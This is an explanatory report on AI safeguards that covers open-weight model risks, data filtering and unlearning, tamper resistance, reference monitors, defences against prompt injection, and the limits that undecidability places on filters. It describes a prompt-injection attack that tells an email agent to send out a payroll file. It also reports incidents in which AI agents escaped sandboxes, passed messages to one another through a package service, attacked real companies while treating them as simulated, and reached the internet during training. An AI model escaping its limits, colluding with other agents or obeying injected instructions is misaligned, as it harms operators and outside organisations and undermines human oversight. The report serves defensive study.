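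Such a delay can help defenders. The UK AI Security Institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of a dangerous ability and when attackers can use it in practice. In 2026 the institute found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If safeguards keep most attackers away from the newest hosted models, defenders have roughly that long to use those models to find and repair flaws first. That is enough time to fix much of the software that companies update regularly. A few months may make little difference to hospitals and water utilities, which often run equipment that takes years to replace.

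The reply also depends on how quickly a successful jailbreak spreads. If an expert spends seven hours developing one and then publishes it, the next attacker may need only a few minutes. When the developer of a hosted model learns of a jailbreak, it can limit the damage by immediately blocking the technique for every customer, as Anthropic did after the Amazon report. Nobody can do that for a model that people have already downloaded, so researchers are also trying to keep dangerous knowledge out of models during training.

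## Safeguards inside the weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's filters. The developer also can no longer correct its mistakes. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model had more than three million downloads a month.

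A developer can still leave dangerous material out of the training data, remove knowledge from the finished model (called unlearning), or train the model so that later fine-tuning does less to restore a dangerous ability. None of this can be permanent, because someone with enough data and computing power can teach the model what is missing or train another from scratch. The practical aim is to make dangerous abilities expensive to restore without ruining useful ones.

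*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) defines the aim. After the most effective attack possible within a budget *B*, and however the attacker words the question, the model's score on the dangerous skill must stay at or below a limit *τ*. The safeguard must also reduce the model's other abilities by no more than *ε*. A claim that a safeguard "survives" further training means little unless the developer gives all three numbers. Testers can try only some of the possible attacks, so even a good result provides assurance but not a guarantee.

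### Leaving material out of training

In the best-known test of data filtering, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. The filtering was meant to limit what the models knew about biological threats, and the researchers measured that knowledge with harmless questions on related science.

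Their filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for listed words, such as "pathogen", and passed more than 91 per cent of documents. A small classifier then checked the rest and discarded those it rated as risky. The classifier used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list flagged, about 8 per cent of the main training set. In the last phase of training, the word list alone removed 9.4 per cent of documents and the full filter removed 5 per cent, so the classifier kept nearly half of the flagged documents.

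On the harder version of the test, in which the models could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance, but their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. They also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million word fragments about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. Even harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles quickly undid the best of those safeguards, but it had no effect on the filtered models.

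Ten thousand steps is still not very many. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone able to run it could probably run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to get than computing time. The harmless dataset and test questions they used cost another team over $200,000 to make, and a dangerous dataset would need rarer expertise.

A filtered model can also use dangerous information it never learned if someone puts it in the request or connects the model to a search engine. The researchers reduced this with circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful subjects. But no combination of defences worked when they both supplied the information and trained the model further. Teaching models false biology worked no better than filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous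 subject.

A filter has to be thorough. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss. The model still did about as well in biology as another OpenAI model of similar general ability that had trained on the full amount. Half of a large collection is apparently enough to learn from, and stray fragments may be too. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 picked up some basic French after training on English documents that contained only the occasional French phrase.

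In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual word fragments instead of whole documents. They chose medicine as the subject to remove and biology as a neighbouring subject to preserve, and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. When a classifier flagged a fragment as medical, they replaced it with a blank marker and did not train the model to predict it. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering fragments also did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology. Both methods worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging, though frontier models are more than a thousand times larger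 than those tested.

Filtering a subject out of the training data makes a model less useful to people who need that subject, such as a vaccine researcher who needs virology. The developer of a hosted model could give trusted users a separate database covering that subject, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, but a developer of open weights cannot control who gets the database once it is public. Filtering also has to happen early, so the developer may discover a faulty filter only after a long and expensive training run, and may have to start again.

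*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method meant to handle mislabelled text. The developer assigns part of the model to the dangerous subject during training, so that what the model learns about that subject collects there and can be deleted afterwards. When some of the labels were wrong, earlier versions of this approach removed more knowledge than filtering the training data did.

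### Removing knowledge afterwards

Developers often discover a dangerous ability only when they test a finished model, so they would much prefer to remove it from that model. In a typical unlearning method, the developer collects examples of the unwanted skill and of the skills to keep, then adjusts the weights to disrupt the model's internal activity on the unwanted examples while holding it steady on the others.

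Proud and Fram tested several such methods on models with up to 8 billion weights, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. No method did all three things needed: remove the skill, withstand further training and leave neighbouring skills intact. Sometimes the knowledge was still there. In one group of eight edited models, accuracy on geography facts fell to between 47 and 60 per cent when testers ranked possible completions of a sentence. But when the testers asked a yes-or-no question about each candidate, every model's top choice was right for every fact. A developer that used only the first test would have greatly overestimated how well the edit had worked.

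They also tried to remove the programming language Perl from a model while keeping two others, Python and Bash. When they edited every layer of the model, its success rate on Perl problems fell slowly from 94 to 46 per cent, then dropped to 11 per cent within six training steps, which left almost no time to stop at the right point. In three of five later runs, the model lost too much Bash before it had lost enough Perl. The researchers then added Bash to the skills to keep, but the same thing happened in all five new runs. Editing a single layer spared the other languages every time, but training on eight examples restored at least half of the lost Perl.

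Even the file format can affect a safeguard. Developers usually train with precise numbers and round them before release, and rounding can erase a change smaller than about 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of a weight. In two of the experiments, the effect of unlearning was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copy than in the version the researchers had been training, probably in part because of rounding. An inspector should therefore test the file that the public will download.

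A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". Larger models might behave differently, but a developer would have to show that before relying on it.

### Training a model to resist alteration

In one kind of tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning on a copy of the model and measures how much harmful behaviour returns. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would restore less of that behaviour, and repeats the process with other attacks. This takes a lot of computing power because each adjustment requires a simulated attack. O'Brien and colleagues left out one well-known method of this kind because in earlier tests it had made models less fluent and damaged unrelated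 abilities without making them resistant to fine-tuning.

Researchers have proposed dozens of defences, and most look better in their inventors' tests than in anyone else's. Inventors often report that their defences withstand thousands of steps of hostile training, but outside testers have confirmed at most several hundred for defences added after the main training. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) put 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, through the same nine kinds of tampering, with 40 settings for each. It scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Every model scored above 0.74 after the attack that worked best on it, and kept at least 90 per cent of its original score on a general knowledge test.

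These results concern whether a model still refuses, so they do not contradict the more hopeful results on data filtering. Removing refusals makes a model answer, but does not teach it facts it never learned. A defence can also be too specific to one kind of attack. Proud and Fram trained models to keep refusing under one kind, and the models did so at least 89 per cent of the time, but a different kind defeated all of them within eight training steps.

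People already use models that have had their refusals removed. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. In July 2026, CTC Sentinel, a counter-terrorism journal published at West Point, reported on tests of how readily models would help terrorists. The researchers found an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on open-weight models altered in this way.

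A developer that wants to know what it is releasing should therefore test the model without its refusals. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing, and trained private versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

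In OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat o3, a leading hosted model of the time, by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. In outside tests, the two scored about the same. The altered model was no better than o3 at hacking, and it completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that the altered model did not reach the "High" level of danger in its safety framework. Wallace and colleagues admit that they may have underestimated a determined attacker, because their training data was small and they did not try adding back the biology data that had been filtered out.

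This kind of test doesn't make a model safer. OpenAI had a reason to release gpt-oss because the test indicated that the model was too weak to do much more harm than existing ones. The same test on a stronger model might give a reason to withhold it.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had a much stronger model to release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with far more training. The extra training also made the model better at hacking, although Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot had not set out to teach it to attack software. The company traced the improvement to security material in its general training text and security tasks in its later training exercises. It removed both from the version it planned to publish but kept the ordinary programming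 tasks.

Moonshot then measured the difference on a test that uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux operating system. The model gets the program's source code, a short hint and three attempts to write a working attack. Constantin (2026) reports the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks not solved |
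|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% | 9.5% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model could not solve, but it reversed only 9.5 points, about a sixth, of the full version's 57.2-point gain over Kimi K3. An attacker can also try more than three times. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, a score of 81 per cent in three attempts would mean about 42 per cent per attempt, and five attempts would raise the score to 94 per cent. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so some would remain unsolved however often the attacker tried, but extra attempts could still make up much of the loss.

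This is probably because hacking and programming require so many of the same skills. To write an attack, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it handles bad input, write a program and fix it when it fails. A model learns all of these skills from ordinary debugging. The released model is very good at ordinary coding, scoring 65.7 per cent on a test of coding agents, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2. Moonshot could presumably have cut the hacking score much further by removing general programming ability, but then few people would have wanted the model.

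Biology seems easier to filter because much of the danger lies in particular facts that appear in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for such precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harm. Hacking is somewhere in between because it requires both specialised facts about known flaws and techniques, which a filter can remove, and general reasoning about code, which it cannot remove without spoiling the product. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between attack and defence among the open problems for data filtering.

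In its experiment, Moonshot started from an existing model and removed material only from the later stages of training, so filtering from the beginning might do more. The published comparison also doesn't cover what happens when someone trains the released model on the missing material. The full version suggests that such material adds at least 9.5 points. Anyone with a suitable dataset and enough computing power can now try this, because the weights can be downloaded from the Hugging Face website (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*).

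### The dispute over open weights

China's National Technical Committee 260 complains that outsiders struggle to check a closed model's safeguards, and that nobody can repair an open model's safeguards everywhere once people start removing them. Both complaints are fair, but publishing a model's weights so that outsiders can check its safeguards also means that nobody can repair them in every copy. A regulator that wanted both inspection and repair could instead require developers of hosted models to let independent inspectors examine the weights on the developers' own machines.

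Supporters of openness say that a few appointed inspectors cannot replace thousands of researchers. Proud and Fram could edit and retrain their models without anyone's permission because the weights were public. Casper and colleagues, who take the risks seriously, also say the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier.

Open models can also help defenders. Moonshot argues that they let people check old software that rarely gets a security review. Filters on hosted models often block such work, and a small hospital may not qualify for a verified account. With an open model, the hospital's staff can check its software on their own machines without sending confidential code to anyone.

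The third argument for open weights is about competition and power. Open weights let smaller firms build products without depending on a handful of large developers, and no company or government can suddenly take the model away from them, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June. Safety advocates object to open weights precisely because they can't be withdrawn. The UK AI Security Institute warns that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

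That irreversibility is the best argument for stricter duties before release. A developer can still publish the weights after waiting three months, but cannot take them back if it publishes too early. Waiting also does harm, since defenders go without the model and rivals may get ahead, but that harm is temporary.

The two sides also disagree about what to compare a new model with. Moonshot says it does not want open weights to push the limits of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro is behind hosted models that have been public for at least three months. K3.1 Pro also scored below DeepSeek's open model on Moonshot's test. Compared with what was already available, the release added little danger. But the score of Moonshot's open models rose from 33.3 to 81 per cent in one generation. If every developer may match what is already available, a series of releases can raise the danger greatly even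 if no single release looks reckless. Wallace and colleagues warned of this in 2025, and recommended that developers consider the absolute risk as well as the added risk.

A law could reasonably require three things before release. The developer could test a version without refusals, as OpenAI did, and report how much ability returns after a stated amount of hostile training. It could publish a comparison like Moonshot's, which Maier suggests requesting from other developers. And it could release the model in stages, offering it first as a hosted service and publishing the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai delayed publishing one model's weights because of cybersecurity risk. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of K3.1 Pro within twelve days of offering it as a service, which leaves little time to discover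 how people might misuse it.

The EU Code already asks for safeguards robust enough to withstand fine-tuning attacks, but it sets no numerical threshold. If a regulator required a model's hacking ability to stay low after any affordable attack, developers would have no known way to release an open-weight model that was also excellent at programming. The rule would in effect ban such releases, leaving the most capable models with the few companies that can afford to host them. Some supporters of strict duties would accept that outcome for models above a certain level of danger.

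Governments would still need other countries to agree. An American or European rule can stop a local company from publishing its weights, but it cannot stop people from downloading a similar model published elsewhere. The best open-weight models of late 2026 are Chinese, so a strict duty would achieve much less without China's agreement.

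## Limiting in code what an AI agent can do

A downloaded model keeps whatever abilities its training gave it, but its operator decides which tools it gets. The program that carries out an agent's commands can refuse any command that breaks a fixed rule, whatever led the model to write it. Operating systems have restricted users and programs in this way since the 1960s. These rules protect operators from their own agents and from outsiders who trick those agents, but they don't stop operators who intend harm, because those operators can delete the rules.

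### The checker that every action must pass

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in 1975, that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. An agent that records invoices needs to read one mailbox and write to one spreadsheet. If its operator gives it only those permissions, an attacker who takes control of it cannot use it to delete messages or browse the web, unless the software that enforces the limits has a flaw.

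The operator can also isolate the agent by running it in a sandbox, often a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own files), and blocking all but a few chosen connections to the outside. For actions that are too risky to allow automatically but too useful to forbid, the operator can have the software stop and ask a person for approval. People who get dozens of such requests a day tend to approve them without reading, so approval works best when requests are rare.

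Engineers call the component that enforces these limits a reference monitor. James Anderson described it in a 1972 report for the US Air Force and set three requirements for it. Every action must pass through it, the programs it checks must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to examine completely. A list of permitted tools does little to limit an agent that can reach the network through a tool nobody recognized as a network connection. A language model cannot serve as its own reference monitor, because nobody can examine billions of weights and establish what the model will refuse.

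A reference monitor also differs from the classifiers that filter requests, which estimate what a text means and are sometimes wrong. The monitor checks simple facts, such as whether an address is on a list. It cannot detect a threat in an email, but it can reliably stop the email from going to an address that isn't on the list.

### An email agent that reads strangers' messages

Suppose an office manager has an agent that can read mail, open files and send messages. The manager tells it to find the report that a supplier asks about in its latest email and send it to Anna, a colleague. Someone has hidden in the supplier's email an instruction to send the payroll file to an outside address. This attack, called prompt injection, works because the model receives the manager's request and the supplier's email as one stream of text, and training has not made models reliably obey only the manager.

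The manager's company could adopt a rule that nothing derived from an untrusted message may be used to choose a recipient. To enforce it, the software labels every piece of data by origin. The manager's request and the address book are trusted, and incoming mail is untrusted. Anything computed from several pieces of data is trusted only if all of them are. Just before a message goes out, the reference monitor checks the label on the recipient's address and blocks the message if the label is "untrusted".

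With a single model, this rule would block almost everything, because once the model has read the supplier's email, everything it writes counts as untrusted, including Anna's address. The designer therefore splits the work between two models. One sees only the manager's request and writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the report's name, opens that file, and sends it to the address listed for Anna in the address book. The other model reads the email and supplies the report's name. It has no tools, and the software labels whatever it returns as untrusted.

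| What the agent tries to do | Where the recipient's address came from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Send the report to Anna | Address book, as the manager asked | Sent |
| Send the payroll file to the outside address | Supplier's email | Refused |
| Send the report to an address the second model made up | Output of a model that had read the email | Refused |
| Send the payroll file to Anna | Address book | Sent |
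| Send Anna a false bank account number | Address book | Sent |

The rule holds no matter what either model writes. At the start, only the request and the address book are trusted, and each later step can produce a trusted value only from trusted values. By induction on the number of steps, any address that passes the check depends only on the request and the address book. An attacker therefore cannot change where the agent can send messages by rewriting the supplier's email. Computer scientists call this property noninterference.

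The labels have to cover choices as well as values. Suppose the program sends the report to Anna if the supplier's email mentions an invoice, and to another colleague, Ben, if it doesn't. Both addresses come from the address book, but what the supplier wrote determines which one the program uses. To keep the guarantee, the software must treat a recipient as untrusted if an untrusted message influenced the choice.

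The proof also assumes that the labelling code is correct, that the agent has no other way to send data, and that the address book can be trusted. The last assumption can easily fail, because many email programs add correspondents to the address book automatically. An attacker might then become a trusted recipient by exchanging one message with the manager.

### What the rule leaves open

The last two rows of the table show harmful actions that the rule allows. If the hidden line names the payroll file instead of the report, Anna receives the payroll file. The company can prevent this by adding a second rule that a file may be sent only to people who already have permission to read it.

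The false account number is much harder to stop. Anna gets it in a message from her own manager's agent, so she may well pay the money. A rule against any untrusted text in outgoing messages would stop the fraud, but it would also prevent the agent from summarising or forwarding mail. Without that rule, a person or a classifier has to judge whether the content is true, and that judgement isn't guaranteed to be right.

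The rule also blocks some legitimate work. If the supplier's email names a new contact and the manager wants the agent to write to that person, the reference monitor will block the message until the manager approves the address. The rule also treats the manager's own orders as trusted. In the 2025 espionage campaign the attackers gave the orders themselves, so labelling data by origin would not have stopped them.

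### What provable limits cost

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). As in the email example, one model plans and another reads untrusted data. The planning model writes its program in a restricted version of Python. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before every tool use.

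The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. It completed 77 per cent of them with provable security, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. It also required the models to process nearly three times as much text. Some tasks fail because the planning model has to write its program without seeing the data. For example, it cannot plan for "do whatever this email asks" because the instructions are in the email. Somebody also has to write the policies. The researchers did not try to prevent misleading summaries like the one with the false account number.

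Later designs are meant to restore some of the tasks that agents lost under earlier ones. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft let the planning model read untrusted data when it has to. The software then treats the model's subsequent commands as untrusted and blocks the risky ones. If the planning model only needs a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted document, the system can pass on just that answer, which is too short to contain an instruction.

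The loss of performance is much greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster and colleagues had the planning model write a complete plan, with alternatives for different situations, before the agent saw any untrusted screen. Their system kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of frontier models on a standard test. An attacker could also use a misleading button to steer the agent into an alternative that the plan allowed but the user did not want, much as the supplier's email could determine the choice between Anna and Ben. A bank might accept these drawbacks in an agent that makes payments, but a customer who wants an assistant to sort out a confusing website probably would not.

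### A machine-checked version

*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) presents computer-checked proofs about a similar limit in Mashin, a system made by McCann's employer for building agent workflows. A Mashin program can only request actions, such as calling a language model or fetching a web page. A wrapper puts each request through four checks, including one on permissions, before carrying it out. The wrapper then performs three more steps, including recording what happened. If a check fails, the program loops forever and the action never happens.

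The proofs apply to every program of this form, including programs nobody has written yet. Testing could only have shown that the requests the testers tried went through the checks. The proof checker Rocq accepted the proofs, which contain 454 theorems in about 12,000 lines.

The central safety property is weaker than it sounds, though. It lets a program act only while a flag is on. The flag starts off, but any check turns it on, even a failed one, and nothing turns it off again. A program could fail one check, then take any action without further checks, and still satisfy the definition. The stronger claim, that every action has to pass its own checks, depends on how McCann wrote the wrapper. The wrapper's definition is only a few lines long, so a reader can inspect it.

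The theorems describe a mathematical model of Mashin, and the software that customers run could differ from it. McCann therefore compared the two on more than 70,000 random sequences of requests. The 188th input exposed a bug in the permissions code that ordinary tests had missed. After the repair, the model and the software agreed every time, which is good evidence that they match but not a proof. The theorems also don't cover whether the permissions are sensible, so if an operator lets an agent email the payroll file to anyone, the checks will allow it.

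### Flaws in the software: OpenAI's July breach

A limit written in code can fail because it allows something harmful, because the software that enforces it has a flaw, or because someone has set it up wrongly. Companies reported serious cases of all three in 2026.

The July break-in at Hugging Face was mainly a failure of software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents in the sandbox were not supposed to reach the internet, but could install programs from an internal package service that had its own internet connection. The agents got out by using previously unknown flaws in that service, which was the only opening the sandbox permitted. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, and the rule against internet access was sensible, but the software failed to enforce it.

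The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says the events did not affect customer data.

Isolation between the agents also failed. Installing a package requires only reading from the package service, but the agents managed to write to it too, and left each other messages there. Agents that were supposed to work alone could then share discoveries and stolen credentials. A read-only service would have removed that channel.

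The incident lasted longer than the four days the Office of Rep. Lieu reported in August. An agent first reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this activity at the time, but the leaders who handled an outage of the package service in early July did not know how significant it was. After OpenAI rebuilt the service, the agents regained internet access on 8 July, and an alert on 19 July led to their discovery.

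### Mistakes in the configuration: Anthropic's cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in six of those runs. The models did not have to break out of the outside testing firm's environment, because a misunderstanding between the firm and Anthropic had left it with an open internet connection. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access.

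The six runs made up three cases:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
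- An internal research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. It also revised its July explanation, which had described the cases as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. In the later assessment, it found that the models had favoured evidence that they were in a simulation and had been reckless in pursuing their task. The open connection gave the models access, but this conduct made the damage worse. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

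In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The sentence in the instructions did not add a second layer, because it only described the configuration, and did so incorrectly. Anthropic now asks outside testers to block internet access by default, verify this before every evaluation, and tell the model what it must not do instead of what is impossible. Meta had a similar case, which it blamed on an outside tester's misconfiguration, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

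### The September pause

On 20 September another OpenAI model got past its restrictions, this time during training. The model was practising web searches on a stored, offline copy of the web. It found a gap in the filter on the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses, and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

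Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more red-teaming. Its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", so the gap undermined the whole case. News reports do not make clear whether faulty code or a wrong setting caused the gap. Either way, the model had a route to the internet that the filter did not block, which violated Anderson's first requirement.

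In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described new offline environments for training and testing. The company tested these environments by having them attacked by its strongest models, which found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. It is much better to find such flaws in a supervised test, but their number suggests that more remain. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI has concluded that isolated environments alone cannot contain highly capable models, and it now also monitors most uses of its models. Outside testers have also found gaps in the company's monitoring of its agents.

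### Gaps in the rule

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in its tests but did not state what they could use it for. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public view, and registered accounts with outside services. The institute considered these actions unsanctioned, and it also reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5. Even a perfect reference monitor would have allowed all of these actions, because nobody had written a rule against them.

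Outsiders often cannot find out who is responsible for writing such rules. For *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied public documents from frontier developers. The documents describe access controls, lists of allowed commands and sandboxes in some detail, but do not identify who decides what those controls permit. The companies may have such people without naming them. But Carlucci and colleagues point out that code reviewers judge one change at a time, so an agent could accumulate broad permissions through small changes that each looked reasonable.

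Few official texts deal with limiting in code what an agent can do. China's Framework 3.0 lists excessive permissions among the risks in its guidance on agents. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to stop an agent, but not to limit its tools beforehand. Legislators who want a rule that inspectors can check might require developers to keep a current list of each agent's permissions and name the person who approves it.

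### How hard the agent pushes

A model's own behaviour still matters when the limits on it are strict. A flaw in a sandbox causes trouble only when an agent looks for it and uses it, and some agents do this far more often than others. When Anthropic recreated a misconfigured test in simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. It had left these out of the July tests.

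Whether an agent can solve its task also matters. The July test contained 898 problems, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the problems the agents discussed in messages to each other. An agent that cannot finish its task by permitted means has more reason to look for others, so Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that each task has a solution.

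These differences matter because developers run many tests. Suppose an agent finds and uses a way out in one run in 100,000. Over 141,006 independent runs, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁴¹⁰⁰⁶, or about 76 per cent. If agents were a hundred times less likely to try, the chance would fall to about 1.4 per cent, even if nobody repaired the flaw.

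## Theorems on what no safeguard can do

Developers can usually make an escape or a harmful answer rarer, but for some rules they cannot reduce the risk to zero, because mathematicians have proved that no program can enforce those rules perfectly. How much this matters in practice depends on the assumptions behind the proofs, which real AI systems only partly meet.

### Predicting what a program will do

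The halting problem is to determine whether a given computer program, run on a given input, will stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program and input.

Suppose a program D could always correctly determine whether any program would stop on any input. An engineer could use D to write another program, G, which reads the code of any program and runs D to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input. G then loops forever if D's answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. If the engineer gives G its own code, G does the opposite of D's answer about it. D's answer is therefore wrong, so D cannot exist.

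A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm always answers it correctly in finite time. Whether a program ever halts is undecidable, although running a program that does halt will eventually confirm it. The difficulty is confirming that a program never halts, because one that is still running after a year might stop the next day.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. One such question is whether a program ever deletes a company's payroll file. Given any program P, an engineer can write a new program that runs P in isolation and, if P halts, deletes the file. The new program deletes the file exactly when P halts, so a method that could always tell whether a program deletes the file would also solve the halting problem. The same argument works for any behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem does not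 cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains a certain word, which a simple search can answer.

### Can anyone contain a superintelligence?

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply this argument to AI systems far more capable than any person. They call such a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever it would harm people and lets it run otherwise. They then describe a program that runs another program in isolation and harms people if the second program ever stops. This program has the same structure as the payroll example. An algorithm that could recognise every harmful program would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

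The proof assumes that a superintelligent machine could run any program on any input, and that the machine's programming language has an explicit operation that harms people. The second assumption removes the need to define harm, which is much of the difficulty in practice.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, accepts the theorem but rejects the conclusion that nobody can make such a system safe. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but engineers need to verify only the one they are about to run. The paper notes that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers can also write a program so that it is easier to verify.

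Alfonseca and colleagues had partly anticipated this. If one particular machine can run any program it receives, predicting what that machine will do is as hard as predicting what every program will do. The Cambridge researchers replied that engineers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs. That reply is harder to defend now than it was in 2021, because people buy coding agents to write and run new programs. But an operator can run those programs in a sandbox with few permissions, without predicting what each one will do. Alfonseca and colleagues dismissed mathematical verification because it works only for restricted programs, and they argued that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not be restricted in that way. However, the restrictions can apply to the software that carries out the machine's commands, leaving the machine itself as capable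 as before.

Certifying one program as safe is different from certifying all programs, as a recent proof illustrates. Mathematicians have long known how to write a program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. If such a program were written to delete the payroll file when it found one, nobody could have certified it as safe before November 2026. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's Claude model, published a proof of the hypothesis in 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. The proof implies that this program will never delete the file, but it does not help with the next program, whose safety might depend on a different unsolved problem.

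### When a perfect filter can exist

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) work out which rules a filter on a language model can enforce perfectly. They define a policy as a set of forbidden outputs, and a guard as a program that reads the user's prompt and the model's output and always decides whether to block or pass the output. A perfect guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, since a guard can block everything or pass everything. They prove that if a model can produce any finite string of characters, a perfect guard exists exactly when the policy is decidable.

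One direction of the proof is short. If the policy is decidable, some algorithm can determine whether any given output is forbidden. The guard runs that algorithm on each output and acts on the result.

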